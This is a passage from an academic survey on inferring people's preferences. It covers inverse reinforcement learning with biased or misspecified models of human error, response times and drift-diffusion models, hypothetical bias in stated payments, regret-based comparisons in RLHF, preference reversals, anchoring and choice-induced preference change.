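An observer who relies on people's own verdicts about what they want is still making a normative assumption, because those verdicts are more behaviour and the observer has chosen to trust them. The result also depends on whose verdict the observer trusts and when, since people's views of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, would be sufficient to separate what people want from their mistakes.

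### Assuming particular mistakes

Evans and colleagues took their assumptions from psychology. People often give too much weight to the immediate future, and psychologists describe this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something $d$ days away by $1+kd$. With $k=1$, \$110 tomorrow is worth \$55 today, so a person would rather have \$100 now. Thirty days in advance, the same \$100 is worth \$3.23 and the \$110 a day later is worth \$3.44, so the person plans to wait for the \$110 but takes the \$100 when the day arrives.

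In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She had ignored a nearer branch of the same shop, so she can't have been heading for a doughnut from the start. Suppose she discounts each option by dividing its value by one plus the number of steps to it. A doughnut is worth 4 to her, the nearer branch is three steps from where she began, and the café is six. She sets out for the café only if she values it at more than 7, because $4/(1+3)$ and $7/(1+6)$ both equal 1. At the door of the second shop, the café is still two steps away, and she gives in only if it is worth less than 12, because $12/(1+2)$ is 4. So she values the café at between 7 and 12, well above the doughnut she ate.

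Alice is naive, because she doesn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but knows herself better, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues' program allows for people of both kinds, along with consistent planners, people with false beliefs and people who choose more or less at random. It then calculates which combinations of beliefs, wants and weaknesses make the observed walk most probable. Given two outings on which someone ate doughnuts and one on which they visited the café, it calculated a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café.

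Of 50 people who saw the same three outings, 54 per cent agreed, which is indistinguishable from an even split given the 7-point margin of error. The evidence from single walks is better. When 120 people knew that the walker was familiar with the area and had favoured the café before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. People who knew neither fact more often suggested false beliefs, for example that the walker hadn't noticed the nearer branch.

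As with the food trucks, agreement with human observers doesn't show that the program is right about the walker. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs another standard. Their program also takes the undiscounted value of each meal as the person's real preference. Someone who thought Alice's real preference was the one she had at the door of the doughnut shop could accept every number in the calculation and still conclude that she wanted the doughnut.

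A person's mistakes can help an observer infer what the person wants, if the observer models the mistakes correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who could go for either of two rewards at the risk of falling into a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist goes for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one is larger. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that experiments in the 2021 study confirmed that inaccurate models of people's biases can lead to large errors about rewards, and that more accurate models reduce these errors.

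### Learning the mistakes from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked whether a computer could learn a person's planner instead. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

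To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and add one of two further assumptions. The first is that what the person wants is already known in some of the tasks, so the program can learn from those how the person plans. The second is that the person is close to rational, so the program starts with a model of a rational planner and adjusts that model and its estimate of the rewards together.

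They tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated people moving through random mazes with seven rewards or penalties. Some kinds were rational, some short-sighted, and some over- or underconfident, and half of the 12 also chose with some randomness. Each method's score is how much reward a perfect planner would collect by following the rewards it inferred, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average of all 12 | Rational person | Noisily rational person |
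|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a rational planner | 67 | 87 | 9 |
| Assume a noisily rational planner | 80 | 74 | 91 |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90 | 87 | 91 |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near rational | 86 | 89 | 91 |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Assume a rational planner, with exact calculation | 72 | 98 | 9 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the learned planner was a neural network that only approximated planning, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximation outweighed the gain from learning. Assuming rationality and calculating exactly scored 96 to 99 per cent for most of the people without noise, including the overconfident ones, but failed completely for some of the noisy ones. Whether exactness or flexibility matters more therefore depends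 on the kind of error.

The program that learned everything from scratch is the clearest practical illustration of the theorem. It recovered almost nothing useful about the rewards. Yet when Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the mazes, it predicted a rational person's next step correctly 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the program that started near rational. Choosing between the two programs by their predictions would therefore have favoured the one that was worse at recovering rewards.

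Shah and colleagues did all of this in simulation, where they knew the true rewards. They also consider it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, since people may have habits specific to each one.

Later work mostly narrows down where the errors can be. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) looks for them in what people pay attention to while they plan. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) allows for people who overlook some features of a task in their first demonstrations and attend to them in later ones that the robot asks for. It fits one reward function to both sets of demonstrations but a separate level of rationality to each. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with people's ratings of a language model's answers, argues for adjusting the level of rationality to the particular responses.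 Earlier methods set one level for a whole scenario, so they also discount the ratings of people who avoided the bias.

### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. A person who is new to films may try several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much she enjoyed each film.

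Their weaker assumption is that her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do well by recommending whatever she chose last. If she loses at most 10 in total over 100 films, and no single film can cost her more than 1, these recommendations lose at most 11. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much better one option is than another. If she settles on thrillers, the observer can tell that they are best for her, but not whether she likes comedies almost as much or not at all.

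The stronger assumption is that she chooses by the logit rule, with a known level of noise, and that her estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. Her choice frequencies then reveal the relative sizes of the rewards, as they would if she had nothing left to learn. The results show that early mistakes need not matter if people eventually overcome them, but they don't cover the smoker, who may go on making the same mistake for forty years.

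### Slightly wrong models

No model of human error is perfect, so it matters how much a slightly wrong one distorts the preferences inferred with it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if an observer misjudges a person's discount rate by any amount, however small, the inferred reward function can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, a distance at which the two are only very weakly related.

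For example, suppose the woman who chooses the country 75 per cent of the time has a discount rate of 0.5, but the observer believes it is 0.51. One reward function that fits her behaviour at 0.51 gives 0 for staying in town, −100.90 for moving to the country, 99.10 for each year of staying there and 200 for moving back. The large numbers almost cancel out at 0.51, but not at her real rate. At that rate, someone with these rewards would choose the country only 29 per cent of the time, so an adviser who used them would advise her to stay in town.

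The example produces a modest preference only with rewards in the hundreds. If the observer knew that the values of being in the country and being in town differed by at most 4, the same error would change the prediction by less than one percentage point. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results. It is difficult to do this without excluding the true reward function.

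They prove a similar theorem for errors about what actions lead to. The angler illustrates this problem, because his behaviour shows what a trip is worth to him on average but not how he values a catch and an empty net separately. But a wrong estimate of how noisily someone chooses doesn't change the ranking, because it only changes the scale of the rewards.

Small errors in measuring behaviour can also lead an observer to infer the wrong preference. A person who picks tea over coffee 51 per cent of the time has the opposite preference to one who picks it 49 per cent of the time, and an observer could easily confuse them. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the rewards has this weakness. Their measure of error ignores how strong a preference is, so it counts confusing these two people as the largest possible error, although giving either person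 the wrong drink would hardly matter.

Skalse and Abate conclude that anyone who uses inverse reinforcement learning to find out what people want should be cautious and check the results. The worst cases in their theorems may be rare, but ordinary cases can also go wrong. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that when a model omits something relevant, the rewards it learns can include the effects of people's beliefs and constraints. If a commuter in a wheelchair always takes the bus because the railway station has no lift, her choices will look like a dislike of trains in a model that ignores lift access.

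### Choices that never conflict

Economists want to know people's preferences partly to judge whether a policy would make people better off. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* surveys methods that, for this purpose, assume people choose rationally. In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed dropping that assumption and ranking one option above another only if the person's choices between them never conflict.

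In their terms, $x$ is unambiguously chosen over $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is also available, whatever the circumstances. These include anything that may affect the choice without changing the options, such as their order. This ranking can't contain a cycle. If $x\,P^*\,y$, $y\,P^*\,z$ and $z\,P^*\,x$ all held, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, but people offered a choice do choose something.

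The method avoids guessing about mistakes, but the less consistent people's choices are, the less we can learn from it about what they want. The smoker refrains at home and smokes at the pub, so the method ranks neither option above the other. This conclusion assumes that the pub is only a circumstance of the choice, not part of the option. If smoking with friends and smoking alone are different options, his choices don't conflict, and they show that he likes the first but not the second.

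Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options or failed to notice something. If an economist discards what the smoker does at the pub, refraining ranks above smoking, but if she discards what he does at home, smoking ranks higher. Deciding which choices to discard means deciding where his planner goes wrong, which requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

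### The rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would choose if they made no errors. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this practice, which they call preference purification. In their view, it treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. They argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an inner agent.

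Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden start with a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. A purifier would ask what he would take if his reasoning were perfect. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden imagine someone with the customer's feelings but no limits on his attention, memory or self-control. This person might still feel more like eating cake when it is in front of him. He hasn't miscalculated anything or overlooked the fruit, so he has no error to correct. The purifier can insist that he really prefers one of the two only by assuming that the inner agent exists and has a preference that the display of food doesn't affect.

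The planner and the reward function correspond to the shell and the inner agent. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the same behaviour fits many different inner agents, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt that there is one to find. Their doubt is most persuasive in cases like the cafeteria, where the person knows everything relevant and only the presentation changes. It is less persuasive when someone is wrong about a plain fact. A woman who puts salt in her coffee because she thinks it is sugar has made a mistake by her own standards, and we can say so without assuming that all her other preferences are consistent. The smoker falls between these cases. He knows what is in the packet, and whether smoking at the pub is a mistake depends on whether his choice there represents him any less than his choice to refrain at home.

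## What statements and response times add to choices

The smoker's doctor could ask him whether he wants to quit, or notice how long he hesitates before lighting up at the pub. Both kinds of evidence are easy to collect. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to both, because they are also behaviour. With suitable assumptions, though, response times can show how strong a preference is, and statements can cover situations that nobody gets to choose.

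### A tally that drifts towards a decision

Psychologists usually explain the timing of simple choices with the drift-diffusion model, which goes back to Roger Ratcliff's work in 1978. A person deciding between A and B first spends a moment taking in the options. A running tally of evidence then starts at zero. It moves at an average rate $v$, the drift, and random noise pushes it up and down along the way. She picks A if the tally reaches $+a$ and B if it reaches $-a$. The drift measures how much more A is worth to her than B, and the threshold $a$ measures how cautious she is. If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, then

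$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2va}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(va).$$

The first formula is the logit model with a precision of $2a$, so more cautious people choose more consistently.

Suppose Clara and Dan both choose A 73 per cent of the time. Clara has a threshold $a$ of 1 and a drift $v$ of 0.5, and takes 0.92 seconds on average. Dan has a threshold of 0.5 and a drift of 1, and takes 0.23 seconds on average. His preference is twice as strong as hers, but he is half as careful. An observer can work this out from their choices and response times. The choice frequencies give $va = 0.5$ for both. If A counts as 1 and B as −1, their choices average 0.46, and dividing this by the mean time gives $v/a$, which is 0.5 for Clara and 2 for Dan. Multiplying $va$ by $v/a$ gives $v^2$, so the drift is 0.5 for Clara and 1 for Dan.

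The calculation assumes that their tallies are equally noisy. If Dan's noise had half the standard deviation of Clara's, he would make exactly the same choices in the same times with a drift of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.25, and his preference would be no stronger than hers. The observer also has to subtract the time spent taking in the options from each response time. If that takes 0.3 seconds and the observer ignores it, the estimated drifts are 0.43 for Clara and 0.66 for Dan, and most of the difference between them disappears.

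### Preferences without assumptions about the shape of the noise

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) ask what response times reveal under much weaker assumptions than those of the drift-diffusion model. They assume that the difference in utility between two options varies from one occasion to the next, and define a person's preference as the average difference. Choice frequencies alone then reveal nothing about that preference. Someone who usually likes tea slightly more than coffee, but occasionally likes coffee much more, will choose tea more often but may get more utility from coffee on average.

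Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery ticket that pays 20 with a probability of one in twenty. Her attitude to risk varies evenly over a certain range, so she takes the sure payment 60 per cent of the time. But her average utility is about 0.05 higher from the ticket than from the sure payment. An observer who assumed symmetric noise, as the logit model does, would wrongly conclude that she prefers the sure payment.

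Their theorem uses the fact that people tend to decide faster when the difference is larger. Let $p$ be the share of occasions on which she picks $x$ over $y$, and let $F_x(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ be the shares of her $x$ choices and $y$ choices that take no longer than $t$. If

$$p\,F_x(t) \ge (1-p)\,F_y(t) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

then every model that fits the data makes $x$ at least as good as $y$. The preference is strict if the inequality is strict at some $t$. In other words, $x$ has to be level or ahead at every deadline. Suppose a woman picks tea on 60 mornings and coffee on 40. If 20 of the tea choices and 10 of the coffee choices took less than a second, and tea stays ahead at every other deadline, she prefers tea. If 5 tea choices and 15 coffee choices took less than a second, the theorem gives no answer, because her coffee mornings may be the ones with intense cravings.

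The proof is short. Let $D$ be the difference in favour of $x$ on a given occasion. Choices made within a given time are those where the difference exceeds some size $s$ in either direction, so the condition means that differences larger than $s$ favour $x$ at least as often as $y$, whatever $s$ is. The average difference is

$$\int_0^\infty \left[\Pr(D > s) - \Pr(D < -s)\right] ds,$$

which therefore can't be negative. The observer doesn't need to know how much faster people decide as the difference grows, but has to assume that the relationship is the same for both options. In the lottery example, the fastest fifth of choices would all be for the ticket, although the sure payment wins overall. The theorem gives no answer there, which is better than a wrong one.

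If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between options that a person never compared. A woman who chooses pears over apples slowly, and pears over plums quickly, probably likes apples more than plums. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show which times to compare. If she picks pears over apples in 80 per cent of trials, she picks apples a quarter as often as pears, so the relevant time is the one within which she makes the fastest quarter of her pear choices. If she picks pears over plums in 75 per cent of trials, it is the time within which she makes the fastest third. She prefers apples to plums if the first time is longer.

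In the published version, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2021) apply these tools to data and report "remarkable prediction accuracy". That supports the link between response speed and strength of preference, but predicting choices is not the same as recovering preferences, as Shah and colleagues' maze programs showed. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) test recovery more directly, using response times to estimate how many people truly prefer each of two options when the presentation pushes everyone towards one of them. The method assumes that two opposite presentations push an undecided person equally hard. Their data came from an experiment that also included a neutral presentation, and the estimate was very close to what people chose there. This is good evidence for the method if the neutral presentation brings out people's true preferences.

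### When nearly every choice is the same

Response times help most when an observer can learn least from choices. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. If a customer dislikes two products, with drifts of 3 and 4 towards skipping and a threshold of 1, she would skip the first 99.75 per cent of the time and the second 99.97 per cent. A hundred offers of each would probably produce no purchases, but she would take 0.33 seconds on average to skip the first and 0.25 to skip the second.

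Li and colleagues divide average choices by average times, as in the calculation for Clara and Dan, and fit a utility function to the results. They tested this in simulations based on three sets of real people's choices and times. Using the times made a program more likely to find a person's favourite option within a fixed period of questioning. Ignoring the time spent taking in the options made the results only slightly worse. But the simulated people chose by the drift-diffusion model, so the test shows how useful times are if that model is right.

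In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) extend the method to existing data, where the observer cannot choose the questions. They prove that errors from choices alone grow exponentially as preferences get stronger, while errors from choices and response times together grow much more slowly. By their formulas, if every comparison has a threshold of 1 and a drift of 1, an observer without response times needs 1.8 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, and about 34 times as many if the drift is 3.

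Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone has the same reward function. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) drops that assumption. It estimates the average strength of preference among people whose preferences differ, using records that don't show who gave which answer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) concerns programs that adapt to a new person from a few examples. It shows that choices alone aren't always enough for this, but that choices and response times together are enough if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

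### Slow for other reasons

People may answer slowly for reasons other than a weak preference. Sawarni and colleagues note that when people compare pieces of writing, reading time may depend on the text. Longer texts would then make people look less sure of their preferences. Li and colleagues point out that people paid to answer questions online may get distracted, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable response times. Random distractions increase the average response time and make preferences look weaker than they are.

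A more serious problem is that response times also depend on how difficult the choice is. Benkert and colleagues recall an example that Amos Tversky discussed in 1972. Almost anyone offered a trip to Paris, or the same trip plus a dollar, takes the dollar at once. Choosing between Paris and Rome takes longer, even for someone who would enjoy one far more than the other. If we took faster choices to mean stronger preferences, we would conclude that the dollar matters more than the city. Some people are also slower at everything. Researchers can correct for this by timing a baseline question, but that doesn't help if one group finds only the main question confusing.

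Even perfectly measured response times can't show why the man avoids the alley. In all three accounts of him, the road has the same advantage when he decides, so all three predict the same drift and the same response times. Response times also can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed accounts, because someone who pursued the worse option with the same vigour would choose just as fast.

### What people say they would pay

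Statements can reveal more than response times, because an observer can ask about anything. The usual worry is that people don't do what they say they would. Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay hypothetical bias. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, compared stated and actual payments in 28 studies that used the same method to measure both. Across 83 comparisons, the median stated amount was 1.35 times the actual payment.

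Other reviews give larger figures. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* puts the overstatement at a factor of two, based on 462 observations from 87 studies, and *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* finds an average ratio of 3.2 across 159 comparisons. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of average. Murphy and colleagues found a few very large ratios, which raise a mean much more than a median. For example, the ratios 1, 1.2, 1.35, 2 and 10 have a median of 1.35 and a mean of 3.1. The bias may also depend on the type of choice, since Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2023), in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, report no such bias when people choose between sooner and later rewards.

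If someone always says she would pay double what she really would, her answers still rank a park above a concert correctly, but they don't show whether she would accept a £20 charge for the park. If she exaggerates more about parks than about concerts, even the ranking may be wrong. Calling the gap between stated and actual payments a bias assumes that the actual payment is the true value, but what a person pays also depends on impulse and on the cash she has that day.

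People can reveal some preferences only by stating them. Hausman's voter can't choose who wins the election, and Aumann's husband can't choose whether his wife survives the operation, but both can say which outcome they prefer. Questions can also isolate one part of a situation whose parts always occur together in life, as Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals do.

### Judging the outcome or the decision

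The woman who keeps choosing the country is an example of how much one question might add to choices. Her choices fit three accounts: she likes choosing the country, she likes living there, or she prefers town but hates moving back. Suppose an observer asks her, while she lives in the country, to compare a year of staying with a year in which she moves to town. If she compares only the rewards of that year, and her answers are as noisy as her choices, she will favour staying 75 per cent of the time under the first account, 50 per cent under the second and 96 per cent under the third. The observer could then tell the accounts apart, as he could from her choices in her last year before emigrating.

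But she may take the question to be about which decision is better, and so also count where each year leaves her. The difference is then 1.10 on all three accounts, and she favours staying 75 per cent of the time whichever is true, so her answers would add nothing to what her choices show. An observer who wrongly thought she was comparing only the year's rewards would conclude that she likes choosing the country, even if one of the other accounts were right.

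Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, study this problem. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's comparisons. Most versions assume that people compare outcomes, meaning the sum of rewards along each course of events. The alternative is that people compare regret, or how far each course falls short of the best decisions:

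$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the best total still available in state $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the best total available after taking action $a_t$ there.

Their experiments use a delivery game in which each move loses a point, a coin gains one and reaching the destination gains 50. Suppose one route goes three moves straight towards the destination and scores −3. The other goes three moves away from it, picks up a coin and scores −2. People who compare these scores by the logit rule, with a precision of 1, favour the detour 73 per cent of the time. But the detour leaves the vehicle six moves further from the destination than the direct route does. Subtracting the point for the coin gives the detour a regret of 5, while the direct route has a regret of 0. People who compare regret by the same rule favour the detour less than 1 per cent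 of the time.

In 2022, Knox and colleagues found that regret explained people's comparisons better than outcomes did, and that a model based on regret gave better estimates of the rewards. In the 2026 study, researchers instead tried to make people follow whichever model the algorithm assumed. They taught everyone the game's points, so the true rewards were known, and then asked them to compare pairs of short routes.

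| What people received | People per group | Moved towards comparing outcomes | Moved towards comparing regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each route's total or regret on the screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in working out one of the two | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The same training, followed by a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| A reworded question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's comparisons already fitted regret quite well.

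In most cases, the comparisons then led to better estimates of the rewards. The exception was the group trained to compare outcomes in the original game. They did what the training asked, but an algorithm that assumed they were comparing outcomes estimated the rewards less accurately from their comparisons than from those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to identifiability problems in the outcome model. For example, adding two points to every move doesn't change any comparison between unfinished routes of equal length, but it makes driving around forever score higher than delivering anything.

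Rewording the question is the easiest of these methods to use outside a game, where nobody knows the true rewards. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards comparing outcomes. But the effect of wording is hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked ten people which path they would prefer to start with. They wanted people to consider both the points on each route and where the vehicle ended up, including luck in the tunnels. The only significant change was towards judging paths by regret, which depends on the decision to enter a tunnel and not on where the vehicle comes out.

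## Preferences that are missing or formed by the question

Rewording a question can change what people compare. It may also change what they prefer, or prompt them to form a preference they didn't have before. All the methods for inferring preferences from choices, statements and response times assume that the preference existed before anyone measured it. But a woman who has never considered what a bottle of wine is worth to her may make up a price when somebody asks, and how they ask may influence her answer. Psychologists call such preferences constructed. People may also be unable to rank two options, however carefully anyone asks.

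### Two ways of asking about a bet

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning \$4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing \$1, for an average payoff of \$3.95. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning \$16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing \$2, for an average payoff of \$3.94.

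In the first experiment, 173 students were shown pairs of bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot, and said which bet they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. A person with a fixed preference should ask more for the bet they chose. Yet 127 of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and students who reversed had rated their preferences as just as strong as consistent students had.

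Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could explain this. Suppose each student truly prefers the safe bet with probability $p$, and sometimes gives the wrong answer when choosing or pricing, at a fixed error rate for each task. The results fell into four groups:

| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
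| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The error rates cancel out of the equations, which leaves

$$p(1-p) = \frac{0.085\times 0.459 - 0.425\times 0.031}{(0.085+0.459)-(0.425+0.031)} \approx 0.29.$$

No probability satisfies this, because $p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.25. The closest value is $p = 1/2$, but then the two kinds of reversal would be equally common.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it too little to allow for the odds. They have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. A second experiment, in which people chose between the bets in 49 pairs and said how much they would pay for each bet, supports this. People chose the safe bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss and 34 per cent when the safe bet did, but which bet carried the larger loss didn't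 affect their prices. The relative size of the two prizes affected their prices but not their choices.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected the psychologists had made a mistake. The abstract of *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) describes experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Grether and Plott paid people according to their answers and let them say they were indifferent. To check whether people asked high prices out of a habit of bargaining, they also asked what a bet was worth without mentioning a sale. The reversals persisted and seemed more common with real money, though economists dispute the measure behind that comparison. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

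Someone with reversed preferences can lose money indefinitely. A student who had chosen the safe bet all three times told Lichtenstein in an interview that he was satisfied with his answers. His final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he liked better, buy that back for 400 and start again, gaining 150 points each time. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 people who had reversed their preferences while playing for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three after hearing about this trick, but two insisted their original answers were right.

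An observer could fit one utility function to the choices alone and another to the prices alone, but having both sets of answers wouldn't show which function reflected the person's real preference. The people who changed their answers may have noticed a mistake, as economists would hope, or formed a consistent preference for the first time during the interview.

Experience does reduce the reversals. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback in and outside markets. Collins and James (2015) credit these factors with making reversals less common. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals are equally common in both directions, as they would be if people had stable preferences and made occasional errors.

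### Prices that depend on an irrelevant number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Their answers could lead to real purchases, because a random draw determined whether a student would buy a product and which answer would be used.

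Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of \$55.64 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered \$16.09. For the ordinary wine, the averages were \$27.91 and \$8.64. But more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. They seemed to know which product in each pair they preferred, but not how much each product was worth to them.

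Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a woman would accept any price from \$5 to \$30 for the ordinary wine, and from \$10 to \$50 for the better one. If the number leads her to consider \$25 and she agrees to buy the ordinary bottle at that price, she has to value the better one at more than \$25 to be consistent. Her later answers will follow from the first, and may look as if they came from a preference she already had. Her purchases could pass the revealed preference test that Afriat showed to be equivalent to having a utility function. Passing it would show that her choices are consistent, but not that her preferences existed before she began to choose.

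Later experiments found weaker effects. The table gives the range of correlations between the irrelevant number and people's prices for different products.

| Experiment | People | Price they stated | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | Most they would pay | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) | 79 | Least they would accept | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 | Most they would pay | Close to zero |
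| Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), first study | 116 | Most they would pay | 0.12 to 0.41 |
| Yoon and colleagues, second study | 82 | Most they would pay | 0.13 to 0.46 |

In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg and colleagues also found no effect on the prices of simple lotteries. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon and colleagues tested whether differences in procedure explained the conflicting results. Neither the source of the number (a social security number or a deck of cards) nor the setting (a class or a laboratory) made a significant difference. In their first study, each extra dollar in the number raised the average price by 19 cents. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects on all kinds of numerical judgement, finds a large effect overall, but a smaller effect or none when the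 numbers are random or people have an incentive to answer well. The social security experiment used random numbers and gave people such an incentive.

The original experiment therefore probably exaggerated how arbitrary prices are. The idea of a range still fits the evidence, because Yoon and colleagues found stronger effects when the low and high numbers spanned more of the prices people would normally give. If a buyer has only a range in mind, that range fully describes what the wine is worth to her, and there is no exact price for an observer to find.

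### Choices that seem to change preferences

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two to keep, and asked them to rate the appliances again. They usually rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Many later experiments used this free-choice design. The usual explanation was that people feel uncomfortable about giving up something good, so they persuade themselves that they chose well.

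In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen proved that the design can show this pattern even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice provides further information about which item the person liked more all along.

Suppose a woman's true ratings of two posters, A and B, are always 6 and 4, but each rating she gives is one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. A quarter of the time, her first ratings of both are 5. The experimenter wants a difficult choice, so he offers her two posters she has rated equally. She picks A because she likes it more. When she rates the posters again, her ratings average 6 for A and 4 for B. The chosen poster seems to have gained a point and the rejected one to have lost a point, although her preferences have not changed.

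The size of this illusion depends on how well her choice reflects her preference. If she picks the better poster 80 per cent of the time, the average gap that opens in favour of the chosen poster is $0.8\times 2 - 0.2\times 2 = 1.2$ points. If she chooses by tossing a coin, the average gap is zero.

To correct for this, Chen and Risen proposed a control group who rate everything twice before choosing. Their choice comes too late to affect either rating, but the woman's ratings would still show a gap of 2 points. If people who chose after the first rating and before the second showed a gap of 2.5 points, only the extra half point could be an effect of choosing. Chen and Risen ran such a control and found a gap there too.

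Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan avoided the problem in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010) by having people make what they believed were choices between hidden holiday destinations, so the choices couldn't reflect existing preferences. Participants still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destination they thought they had chosen, but not when a computer had made the choice. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), a meta-analysis by Hagai Enisman and colleagues, found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations across 43 studies with corrected designs. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences, but by less than the original experiments suggested. Most of this evidence comes from choices between options that people initially liked about equally.

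### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

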